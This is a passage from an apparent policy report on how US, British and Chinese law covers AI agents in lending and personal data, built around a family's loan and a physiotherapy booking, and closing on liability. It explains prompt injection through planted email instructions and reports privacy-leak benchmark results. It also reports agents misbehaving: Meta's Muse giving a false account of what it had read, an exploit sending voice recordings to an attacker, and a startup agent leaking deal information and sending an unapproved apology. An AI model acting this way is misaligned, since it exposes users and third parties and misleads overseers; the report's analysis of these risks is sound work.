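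The lender must still obey older laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons, whether a person or an agent turned them down. California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions will add duties for some lenders in 2027. Hospitals must also obey ordinary medical law, but using an agent does not bring them under the three state laws on frontier developers.

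Other federal work on agents is voluntary. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* introduced a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page describes the programme's first task as helping industry write technical standards, partly by holding meetings and looking for gaps in existing standards. The programme also supports open protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging information. Such standards could let a lender confirm that an agent really acts for Mrs Thom, but they would not determine whether the lender should have given her the loan.

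American cybersecurity officials have gone further in addressing deployers. Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes advice that six agencies, including those of the United States and Britain, issued on May 1. It covers agents in government, critical infrastructure and industry, and recommends controls on their identity and access, human oversight and simulated attacks. Following the advice would make a bank's agent more secure, but a bank cannot be fined for ignoring it.

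### Britain's existing law

Britain has no statute on AI agents. Regulators apply the laws they already enforce. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees the conduct of financial firms, does not plan extra regulations for AI because it thinks existing frameworks deal with many of the risks and that detailed rules would become outdated.

The FCA belongs to the DRCF, along with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. On October 30, 2026, they published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) quotes its central point, that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The regulators ask businesses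 to think about how customers will know when an agent is acting for them, give it permission and correct mistakes.

Neither the statement nor the letter that the DRCF (2026) sent to ministers on November 16 creates new duties. The letter sets out what the regulators expect from companies bringing personal agents to Britain. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains that the regulators want these companies to contact them early, meet existing requirements before launch and reassess the product when it changes. They ask the same of banks and telecoms companies considering partnerships with agent providers. A company can lawfully decline an early meeting, but it must still obey the laws that the meeting would have covered.

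Consumer law is one of them. The CMA has published practical guidance for businesses that use agents. In the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, Karen Croxson, a senior CMA official, says that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do. If Mrs Thom's agent recommended a lender because that lender paid the agent's owner a commission, and nobody told her, the owner could be breaking the law on misleading customers. The CMA can decide such cases without first going to court, and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

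Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on November 24. Muse can renew car insurance, chase refunds and shop online. According to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spoke to Meta in the weeks before the launch, and Meta made its terms fairer as a result. Sarah Cardell, who runs the CMA, said it still had to examine how Muse works in practice. Meta also agreed to report voluntarily to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

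The CMA's intervention shows that a regulator can change an agent's terms without a new law. It is weaker evidence about the agent's behaviour, because an agent with fair terms can still make bad choices. Meta is also large enough to attract attention from several regulators at once, whereas a small company might start selling a similar agent before any of them knew about it.

### When an agent needs permission to arrange a loan

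The FCA has rules much more specific to the loan. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which the FCA published on the day Muse launched, sets out its expectations of financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. A business whose agent carries on a regulated activity may need the FCA's authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider.

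One such activity is credit broking, which includes introducing people to lenders so that they can borrow. An agent that only explains Mrs Thom's spending probably isn't a credit broker. It may become one if an update lets it recommend particular loans or submit applications, as Legal 500 points out in almost the same example. The company would then have to assess whether it needed authorisation for the new feature, even if the agent's advertised purpose stayed the same.

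Britain's test depends on what the agent does, whereas the EU's AI Act gives more weight to the uses a provider has excluded. If an agent regularly arranged credit, small print saying that it "does not arrange credit" would give its provider little protection in Britain. The test suits agents well because they can do things their makers didn't advertise.

It also creates a difficulty for the company, because an agent that can browse the web and fill in forms may be able to apply for a loan even if nobody designed it to. To be safe, the company has to find out what its agent does in practice or block lenders' websites. And if Mrs Thom ran free software such as OpenClaw on her own computer, it might be hard to identify any business acting as her broker.

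*Regulatory overview*, the documentation for a project on lending agents, notes that a firm that carries on credit broking without permission commits a criminal offence under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The FCA can also fine firms that break its rules, censure them publicly and ban individuals from regulated work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*.

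The need for permission already seems to affect what companies build. Seers reports in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse* that the American version of Muse can use people's bank balances, investments and mortgages to give personalised guidance, while the British version cannot. Meta says it wants to connect Muse to British banks, but only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. For now, Muse could not read Mrs Thom's bank statements, which is the first step in her loan application. This may protect her from a bad loan, but it may also leave her with a worse choice of lenders than an American using the same product, which is the usual drawback of requiring permission first.

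An authorised lender does not need new permission just to use an agent, but the FCA's Consumer Duty still requires it to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. Senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the agent, and they must take reasonable steps to understand the risks and oversee the system. The FCA also expects a firm to know how much autonomy its agent has and how to control it "in real time and in stress situations". That standard is hard to meet if the developer of the firm's model reveals little about it.

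The FCA also asks lenders to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether they should accept payments on its instructions. Consumer credit law makes this harder. Before a customer signs, the lender must provide a prescribed form that sets out the main terms of the loan. If the lender sends the form to Mrs Thom's agent and the agent accepts the loan within a second, the lender may have provided everything the law requires without her having read any of it. The lender could avoid this by requiring her to open the form herself before it accepts her agreement.

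### Where the British approach leaves gaps

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The survey describes only the firms that took part, but it suggests that British rules already apply to many systems in use, whereas the EU's duties for high-risk systems will not apply for another year.

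The same article reports a gap that the FCA cannot close. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that tools that give general information rather than a personal recommendation are outside financial regulation. He thought Parliament might eventually have to move the boundary. An agent could tell Mrs Thom that people with her income often consolidate their debts, and she could reasonably take this as advice. The distinction between information and advice is workable for a chatbot that knows nothing about her, but an agent that has read her emails will probably choose even its general remarks for her.

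Financial regulation also seldom applies to the companies that supply a lender's model, so lenders have to rely heavily on contracts with them. Legal 500's article on Muse recommends that these contracts specify which systems an agent may access, which changes need approval, who can suspend a feature and what records each side can see. A large bank can negotiate such terms, but a credit union, a small non-profit lender, may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

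The FCA is trying to learn about failures sooner. Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, said in October that the regulator's existing rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. She also promised a framework for agents in finance, covering their identity, the authority customers give them, accountability and how they carry out transactions. These plans could make the current rules much easier to apply, but the framework doesn't exist yet. The ICO hasn't published its guidance on agents either. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities*, expects it in spring 2027.

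Britain has fewer existing rules to apply to agents outside finance and commerce. None of the DRCF's four members decides whether a council has judged the Thoms' housing claim fairly. The ICO can investigate how the council used their data, and a court can review whether the decision was lawful, but no regulator authorises the council's agent as the FCA would authorise a credit broker. Britain's approach works best where a strong regulator already exists, so a family can have more protection when borrowing £2,000 than when asking the state for help with rent.

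### China's opinions and its binding rules

In May 2026, China issued implementation opinions on intelligent agents, its term for AI agents. Such opinions tell ministries and local governments which policies to carry out. The Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal government rules to create penalties, so an official cannot fine a company solely for departing from the opinions. Companies still have reason to take them seriously, because regulators often turn such policies into technical standards and then into binding rules.

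The enforceable duties come from older measures. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, make companies that offer generative AI to the public in China responsible for the content their services produce. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads enforcement. A personal agent like Mrs Thom's would fall under the measures. They exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a bank's agent that dealt only with internal files could be outside them.

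Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law also applies to deployers. It requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. People can ask for an explanation of a decision that has a major effect on them, and can refuse to accept it if it was made only by automated means. Deployers must assess the effects on people before they start making automated decisions. Fines for serious breaches can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

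Banking rules issued in 2020 are more specific about online loans. A commercial bank must have people check some of the loans that its risk models approve automatically, and must define in advance what triggers a check. It cannot outsource the management of those models. These rules come closer to a binding requirement for human oversight of a lending system than anything in the American guidance. But they predate agents built on language models. Like their American counterparts, they concentrate on models that estimate risk, so an agent that gathers an applicant's documents could receive much less attention than the model that scores the applicant.

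### The same loan in three countries

The table shows the main rules that would apply to a loan like Mrs Thom's in December 2026.

| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | State safety laws if it is a large frontier developer; voluntary federal commitments | No general duties for developing a model | Duties if it offers a generative AI service to the public |
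| Company offering the borrower's agent | Consumer law, and in some states a loan broker's licence | Consumer law, and FCA authorisation if the agent acts as a credit broker | Content duties, and in some cases a security assessment and algorithm filing |
| Lender using an agent | Ordinary lending law; federal model risk guidance excludes the agent | Consumer Duty and senior managers' responsibility | Human checks on some automatic approvals |
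| Main enforcers | State attorneys general, bank supervisors, Federal Trade Commission | FCA, CMA, ICO | Internet regulator, financial regulator |

Suppose Mrs Thom's agent misreads her income, reports £2,400 a month instead of £1,400, and obtains a loan she can't repay. In the United States, the laws on frontier developers would be irrelevant, and federal law does not generally require lenders to check that a borrower can afford an unsecured personal loan. In Britain, lenders do have to check affordability. If the company that owns the agent was acting as a broker without authorisation, it would also have committed an offence, so the FCA could pursue both that company and the lender. In China, the result might depend on whether the bank required a human check when income figures were unusual.

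If the agent makes the opposite mistake and reports £400, the lender will probably refuse. American law may then help the applicant more than British law. A lender in the United States has to give her specific reasons, so she could learn what to dispute from a letter citing insufficient income. A British lender usually doesn't have to give detailed reasons if a person made the decision, though she has further rights if the decision was solely automated. In China she could ask for an explanation if automated decision-making had a major effect on her.

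All these rights depend on the refusal reaching her. A lender that has dealt only with her agent may send the letter to the agent. Because the agent's goal is to find a loan, it could file the letter without telling her and apply to the next lender with the same wrong figure.

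## What happens to personal data when an agent acts, and what would protect it?

Every lender that Mrs Thom's agent applies to, including those that refuse her, receives a copy of her financial details. An agent needs personal data to be useful, and much of its work is passing that data to others. Some of the data is about people who don't know the agent exists.

### Booking an appointment

Suppose Mrs Thom has connected a personal agent to her email, calendar and payment accounts, and asks it to book her a private physiotherapy appointment. The agent finds her doctor's referral letter, checks when she is free, fills in the clinic's form, pays a deposit and adds the visit to her calendar.

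| Step | What the agent may read | What it may pass on or keep | Whose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the referral | The doctor's letter, and an email from her sister that also mentions back pain | Her diagnosis, in the record of the task | Mrs Thom, her doctor, her sister |
| Choose a time | The family calendar | Free times, perhaps with the reasons for the busy ones | Mr Thom, the children |
| Fill in the form | Her details and address book | Her condition, her wheelchair use, an emergency contact's number | Mrs Thom, the contact |
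| Pay the deposit | The balance and recent payments on a joint account | A card payment to the clinic | Mr and Mrs Thom |
| Finish | The whole record | A note for next time, such as "has a back condition, short of money" | Mrs Thom |

The clinic needs only Mrs Thom's contact details, referral, access needs and deposit, but the agent has handled much more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes seven states that information can pass through: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. It argues that traditional data governance deals with collected information. Here, the agent could infer from the referral and the bank balance that Mrs Thom can't afford a full course of treatment, which she may not have told anyone.

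Commercial agents have two main kinds of long-term memory: a store of facts about the user and the ability to look back through old conversations. Either could bring her diagnosis into an unrelated task months after the appointment.

### When sharing is appropriate

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains why some of this sharing is harmless and some is not. It holds that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting in which somebody shared it. As *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains, a setting's norms depend on the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the terms on which it moves, such as confidentiality. Changing any of these can turn an ordinary exchange into a violation.

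Mrs Thom's doctor can send her diagnosis to her physiotherapist in confidence. If her agent sends it to her landlord, the agent breaks the norms under which she confided in her doctor. Labelling facts "secret" or "public" isn't enough, because whether a fact should be shared depends on who receives it. Her landlord may have good reason to know that her benefit doesn't cover the rent, but her physiotherapist has none.

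Her sister's position is harder, because she wrote about her own health to one person and never agreed to let an AI company process it. Mrs Thom can consent only for herself. Mrs Thom probably breaks no data protection rule by using the agent, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity. But that exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the tools for that activity, so a company that decides how to use the sister's data needs its own legal basis. For ordinary data, it might rely on its "legitimate interests", weighed against the sister's. For health data, it also needs one of a short list of exceptions, which doesn't include legitimate interests.

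Email companies have always stored messages from people who never accepted their terms, and a human secretary would read the sister's email too. An agent can also extract the diagnosis, store it separately from the email and use it in another task. The secretary might remember the diagnosis, but she would probably understand that the sister had told Mrs Thom in confidence.

In three Hong Kong cases, domestic workers applying for loans gave lenders their employers' names, addresses and phone numbers without asking. When the workers defaulted, lenders contacted the employers, and one lender threatened to send a debt collector to an employer's home. PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026) reports that the territory's privacy regulator found all three workers had broken the rule against using personal data for a new purpose without consent. An agent that filled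 in a lender's "contact person" box from Mrs Thom's address book would create the same problem, possibly without her noticing. The regulator published guidance on agents and privacy on the same day as these findings.

### How data reaches the wrong place

The simplest cause is that the agent has access to more data than it needs. Email services usually let an agent read a whole mailbox, although the task may need only one letter. This is convenient for Mrs Thom, who doesn't have to find the letter herself, but it means any mistake can involve anything in the mailbox.

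A second cause is memory. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites earlier research which found that 96% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory were created without users asking for them, and that 28% of entries contained personal information. An agent that had learned about Mrs Thom's back while booking physiotherapy might mention it months later when asking the landlord to mend a window.

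Data can also cause harm when combined. Gardhouse and colleagues imagine somebody with one agent for scheduling, another for financial planning and a third for browsing. Each may use only what it needs, but if one company runs all three, it could combine their data, or a single breach could expose all of it. Regular Tuesday appointments, payments to a clinic and searches for benefits could together reveal an illness that Mrs Thom never mentioned to any of the agents. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such hidden risks across separate sessions.

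Training creates a more lasting problem. If a company trains a new model on Mrs Thom's messages, the model may later reproduce parts of them, and nobody can delete them from the model as they would a file. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which Britain's ICO warns that erasing someone's data may require a company to retrain the model or delete it.

All of this can happen without an attacker. Gardhouse and colleagues report that in 2025 a startup's agent disclosed confidential information about a possible company acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved.

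An attacker can cause such disclosures through prompt injection, by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. This works because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and can treat the email's instructions as the user's. An email that looked like a clinic's newsletter could contain instructions for Mrs Thom's agent to forward her medical letters. The attacker needs an agent that can read untrusted material, access private data and send information out, all of which an agent booking an appointment from her inbox can do.

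### What the tests found

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested whether agents disclose too much when nobody is attacking them. They built a simulated workspace with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a shop. Each of the 117 scenarios contained some items the agent had to share and others it had to leave out. In one, a user asked the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, but the shopping list also included personal purchases. The researchers counted a disclosure if even one forbidden item appeared in the agent's output.

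The 15 agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of scenarios on average, and 12 of them did so in more than half. The table shows five of the agents.

| Model | Shared everything required | Disclosed something forbidden | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.1% | 60.7% | 6.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% | 0% |
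| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0% |

An agent can also appear to protect personal data because it refuses many tasks. The researchers therefore calculated the disclosure rate on attempted tasks as *L*/(1 − *R*), where *L* is the share of all scenarios with a disclosure and *R* is the share the agent refused. One model disclosed something in 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9%, so its rate on the tasks it attempted was 32.4%.

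These rates are too high to serve as estimates for everyday use, because the researchers used a search program that favoured scenarios in which other models had completed the task and leaked data. They describe the result as a stress test. The comparison between agents is more informative, since all of them faced the same scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 completed similar shares of the tasks, but Grok disclosed something nearly seven times as often. A company that chose an agent by how well it finished tasks could easily buy one that often discloses personal data. Newer models have since appeared and may do better.

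CIMemories, a test that Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2025, examines long-term memory instead. The test gives a model the profile of an invented person and a task, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord, according to *Privacy Collapse* (2026). Labels show which facts the model should not share for each task, such as medical history in a loan application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models violated these norms for up to 69% of the facts.

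A test of one task can understate the risk from an assistant that somebody uses for years. A private fact with a 0.6% chance of leaking in each task would have about a 25% chance of leaking at least once in 48 independent tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) measured this build-up in a small model, which by the 48th task had leaked about 26% of the facts it should have withheld. The same model stayed below 5% after training designed to teach it which disclosures suit which settings. But *Privacy Collapse* warns that training a model to be more helpful may also make it volunteer more private information, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

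In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues ran about 3,800 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, using accounts for two invented people. They gave these people unusual details, so an agent that produced one must have remembered it. The memory that users could inspect contained about 20% less than the agents had kept. Pasting in text that happened to contain a word such as "remember" made some agents store more, by 25% for Copilot, 15% for Claude and 10% for Gemini.

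Deleting everything greatly reduced what the agents revealed, but all five still disclosed something afterwards, including details about health and self-harm. The researchers also showed that Gemini could leak remembered facts to the recipient of an email, with a leakage rate of 31.9%. That rate is weak evidence about ordinary emails, because it comes from a demonstration on one product with material crafted to cause disclosure. The deletion results apply more widely, because they show across all five products that a user can press "delete" without removing everything.

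### Where data protection law strains

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires an organisation to collect personal data for a specified purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. The rule is easier to apply to a clinic's booking form than to a personal agent, whose purpose may be to help with whatever its user asks. If the company states the purpose that broadly, the rule excludes almost nothing. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent may have no single original purpose with which to compare later uses. Treating each task as a separate purpose would restore some of the rule's force, since an agent booking physiotherapy has no reason to write to the user's landlord.

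Data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, is hard to apply when an agent searches for information. The agent may have to search 40 emails to find the one with the referral, because it can't identify that email in advance. But it doesn't have to keep the other 39 or send them to the clinic. The rule is much easier to follow if an organisation applies it separately to what the agent reads, stores and discloses.

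Consent has to be specific and informed, which is difficult when Mrs Thom clicks "allow" in September for a task she thinks of in December. Asking her again before every search would make her consent more specific, but she would soon approve requests as carelessly as an officer who handles 1,000 a day. She also cannot consent on her sister's behalf, however often she is asked.

Organisations must also assess the impact on people's privacy before starting any processing likely to be high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these assessments assume a fairly stable set of operations, whereas an agent may choose a new source of data while it works. The GDPR already requires organisations to review the assessment when the risk changes, but they have to notice the change first. Techniques such as replacing names with codes also suit a finished dataset better than emails that arrive in the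 middle of a task.

The law still applies to agents despite these difficulties. Spain's data protection authority published a guide in February that says organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do with personal data, according to *AEPD Warns on Agentic AI* (2026), a summary of press coverage. The guide tells them to document where data goes and which other companies handle it. A company that tries to do this before launch may find that it doesn't know where its agent sends personal data.

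EU governments may ease some of the rules. The position they agreed in October would clarify when a company has a legal basis for using personal data in AI. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explains that it would also create an exception, with safeguards, for some sensitive data used in developing and running AI systems. Depending on the final wording, that exception could give a company a firmer basis for handling the sister's email without giving her any more say.

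### Meta's Muse

Meta first launched Muse on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. The agent can read email, fill in forms, make purchases and keep working after the user closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of remembering friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. This helpful feature depends on keeping health or religious information about people who may not use Muse.

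Meta designed several protections. It keeps each user's agent and data in a separate virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud. A second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something, and it can use passwords without seeing them. Meta says it does not share conversations or the data on the machine with its advertising systems. Training Meta's models on users' interactions was the default, but users could opt out.

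One of the strongest protections is to encrypt each user's whole machine with a key that only the user holds. Business Today's *Meta launches Muse AI* reports that Meta planned to do this later in the year. Until then, users had to rely on Meta's own controls to keep its staff and other systems away from their data.

Reports of faults soon followed. Chen (2026) wrote in *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* that Meta's internal tests had found unauthorised uploads and a case in which Muse opened a child's private photos. That claim comes from a small outlet and needs better support. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* describes a more detailed account from Jason Aten, a technology writer. Muse sent Aten a notification suggesting a column based on his text conversation with a colleague. He remembered refusing it access to his messages.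 Muse told him it had seen only the notifications on his screen, but he found that a feature for copying messages to Meta's servers was on and had reached row 187,462 of his message database.

This is one user's experience, and it does not establish how the feature came to be on. It does show a limit of Meta's safeguards, because asking the user before Muse sends an email does not protect people whose messages Meta has already copied. The colleague had no setting to change. Muse's own account of what it had read was also a poor substitute for a log. TechRadar also reports that a security researcher had found a way to make Muse send a user's voice recordings to an attacker's server.

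*Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, October 2026) reports that Muse remembers users' friends, family and contacts, and that it could draw on data from the 3.9 billion users of Meta's services.

Muse launched in Britain on November 24, with fairer terms and a voluntary scheme for reporting to the ICO. In TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’*, Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, says his office told Meta before the launch that users and "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Applied strictly, that requirement would help Aten's colleague and Mrs Thom's sister, though it is hard to see how either could control an agent they don't know about. The scheme should let the ICO find faults earlier than it would from complaints. Its value depends on what Meta reports, but the ICO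 keeps its ordinary powers to investigate and fine.

### What privacy regulators have done

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. On December 4, 2026, it announced that several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train AI models on private messages they obtained through agents or similar tools, but had promised not to after talks with the regulator. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) says that such training seriously intrudes on both users and non-users and breaches the GDPR.

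This went further than the British measures because it stopped a particular use of data. It also protects correspondents without requiring them to do anything, whereas the regulator's advice to opt out of training helps only people who know that a company has their data. But the promises concern training on private messages, so they don't prevent an agent from reading the sister's email, remembering her diagnosis or repeating it. The regulator has won commitments from several companies on health and other sensitive data, and is still negotiating. It says it will take further action if necessary, and it may have to inspect the companies' training data to know whether they have kept their promises.

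The ICO is at an earlier stage. It launched a project on agents in October, as Hunton's *Privacy & Cybersecurity Law Blog Update* (2026) notes. Its call for evidence closed in mid-November, and it plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. Malcolm, the ICO director responsible for innovation, says it is considering whether permissions that change as an agent works create security risks, and how a company can explain the risks of what users authorise. The ICO and the consumer regulator advise people to connect few accounts at first, check whether each permission is for one task or permanent, and learn how to delete what an agent remembers. This is sensible, but if the memory page leaves out a fifth of what the agent has kept, even a careful user will miss some of that data.

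The Global Privacy Assembly, an annual meeting of privacy regulators from around the world, adopted a Resolution on Privacy-Protective Agentic AI in Brussels in November 2026. Canada's privacy commissioner sponsored it and the ICO co-sponsored it. LSDI, an Italian website, reports that the resolution centres on existing data protection duties and human oversight. HK01's *私隱公署打擊「起底」奪全球執法大獎 牽頭草擬代理式AI私隱決議* (2026) adds that it urges organisations to consider privacy when they design or use agents, and encourages developers to look for new technical solutions. Hong Kong's regulator helped to draft it. The resolution creates no legal duties, but over 200 representatives from 80 countries took part in the closed sessions, according to LSDI's *GPA 2026*. Few regulators will agree with a company that argues data protection law doesn't apply to agents.

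### What would protect the data, and at what cost

People seem to care about safeguards as well as who receives their data. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a study of 300 ChatGPT users in which safeguards such as removing names affected people's judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. But a clinic can't treat an anonymous patient, so an agent that books medical appointments needs other protections.

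The first is access for each task, which applies the principle of least privilege by giving an agent only the access and powers its present task needs. For the physiotherapy booking, the agent could search messages from Mrs Thom's doctor, see when the family is busy but not why, and pay one clinic up to a set amount. It would lose that access when it finished. Muse already does something similar for payments, with single-use card numbers that hide the user's real card. Narrow access also limits prompt injection, because an agent that can write only to the clinic can't forward medical letters to a stranger.

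If access is granted per task, some tasks will fail or take longer. If the referral came from a hospital address the agent couldn't search, the agent would have to ask Mrs Thom. It also couldn't offer unprompted suggestions based on the whole inbox, which are much of what Meta is selling. Ready-made permissions for common tasks would spare her most of the questions. Access per task is worth the remaining inconvenience wherever an agent can both read private messages and contact other people.

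A second protection is to divide the agent's memory into compartments, such as health, money and home. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking who the audience is before any memory reaches the model, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) extends such checks to every stage of the memory's life. Checking first is safer than telling the model to be discreet, since a model can't repeat a fact it has never received.

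But a strict division could hurt the Thoms. Mrs Thom's disability is private when her agent writes about a broken window, but it is also the main reason for the council to let the family stay in their home. An agent that kept health separate from housing might leave her disability out of the claim. She would need to be able to approve a particular exception, and the agent would need to recognise when to suggest one.

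With expiry dates, the agent would delete information that has served its purpose. It could keep the appointment time until the visit and discard the sister's email as soon as it found the email irrelevant. Mrs Thom would sometimes have to repeat herself. A more serious problem is that deletion can destroy the original emails an auditor needs. The company could store a log for a fixed period where the auditor can read it but the agent can't use it in another task. The company would also have to test that deletion works in every store, because the five products in Jarin and colleagues' study failed that test.

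A ban on training with private messages inconveniences the user least. Mrs Thom's agent would book the appointment just as well. Future models might improve more slowly, because real messages contain awkward situations that invented ones lack, and smaller developers might find substitutes expensive. Paying volunteers for their messages wouldn't fully solve this, because their conversations also include messages from other people. The ban is justified even if it slows progress somewhat, because the harm from training is very hard to reverse and the people it affects have so little chance to object. Regulators could apply the ban to every company instead of relying on promises from a few.

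Finally, companies should reassess an agent when its functions change. Meta hopes to connect Muse to British bank accounts, and permission to read someone's email shouldn't carry over to an agent that can combine it with their spending. A full assessment of every software update would delay security fixes and soon become a formality. It would be better to reassess an agent when it gains a new source of data, a new kind of recipient, a longer memory or a new power to act. Goel and Gurevych built their test so that others can generate new scenarios and run it again, which means a company can't cite expense as a reason to skip such a test before adding bank accounts. Three simple changes to the agents they tested cut disclosures by 33 to 36 percentage points on the tasks the agents attempted and helped them complete more tasks, so at least some discretion doesn't make agents less useful.

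## Can liability after harm replace rules before it?

Testing an agent, narrowing its permissions and reassessing it when it changes all cost money before the agent has harmed anyone. A government could instead require none of these steps and make companies pay for any damage their agents cause. Liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, already applies to most organisations that use agents, and it doesn't require anyone to predict how agents will fail. But relying on liability alone makes sense only if people harmed by agents can find someone to sue, win the case and recover their losses.

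### Whether anyone is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what a learning machine does. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. A manufacturer passes control to the operator by explaining how the machine will behave. A householder who burns down his home with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. When a machine changes its own behaviour after the sale, neither the manufacturer nor the operator fully controls it.

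One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns when and where people need it. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted itself to the building. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

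Although the lift's manufacturer could not have predicted that particular wait, it could have predicted that a learning lift would sometimes strand somebody, and it could have set a maximum waiting time. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but it is the main one for compensation. English law makes the keeper of a tiger pay for an attack even if the keeper was careful and could not have known whom it would attack. A legislature can impose the same kind of liability for harm caused by agents, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

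Deciding who should pay is harder when several organisations contributed to the harm, as they might if the Thoms lost their home. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Reed and colleagues point out that some risks arise only when different companies' technologies interact, so no supplier may know about them until the agent is in use. Gardhouse and colleagues add that making providers disclose more does not solve the problem, because responsibility remains fragmented.

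Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, answer that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior review. The council made that choice, the Thoms know where to find it, and it can try to recover the money from its suppliers. This is a good reply, but it describes what the law could do more than what it does now. Reed and colleagues note that liability for the failures of a machine or a human agent usually depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took, so people are not liable for every failure.

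Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no defendant who had used this defence successfully. Business groups objected that the bill might prevent companies from presenting relevant evidence about their AI. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

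A company in California therefore can't argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which is close to Matthias's point. People who sue must still prove the rest of their case.

### Negligence, agency and contract

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required passengers to request the discount before they travelled, and the airline refused to pay him. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found for Moffatt. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, the tribunal awarded him C$650.88, essentially the difference between the two fares.

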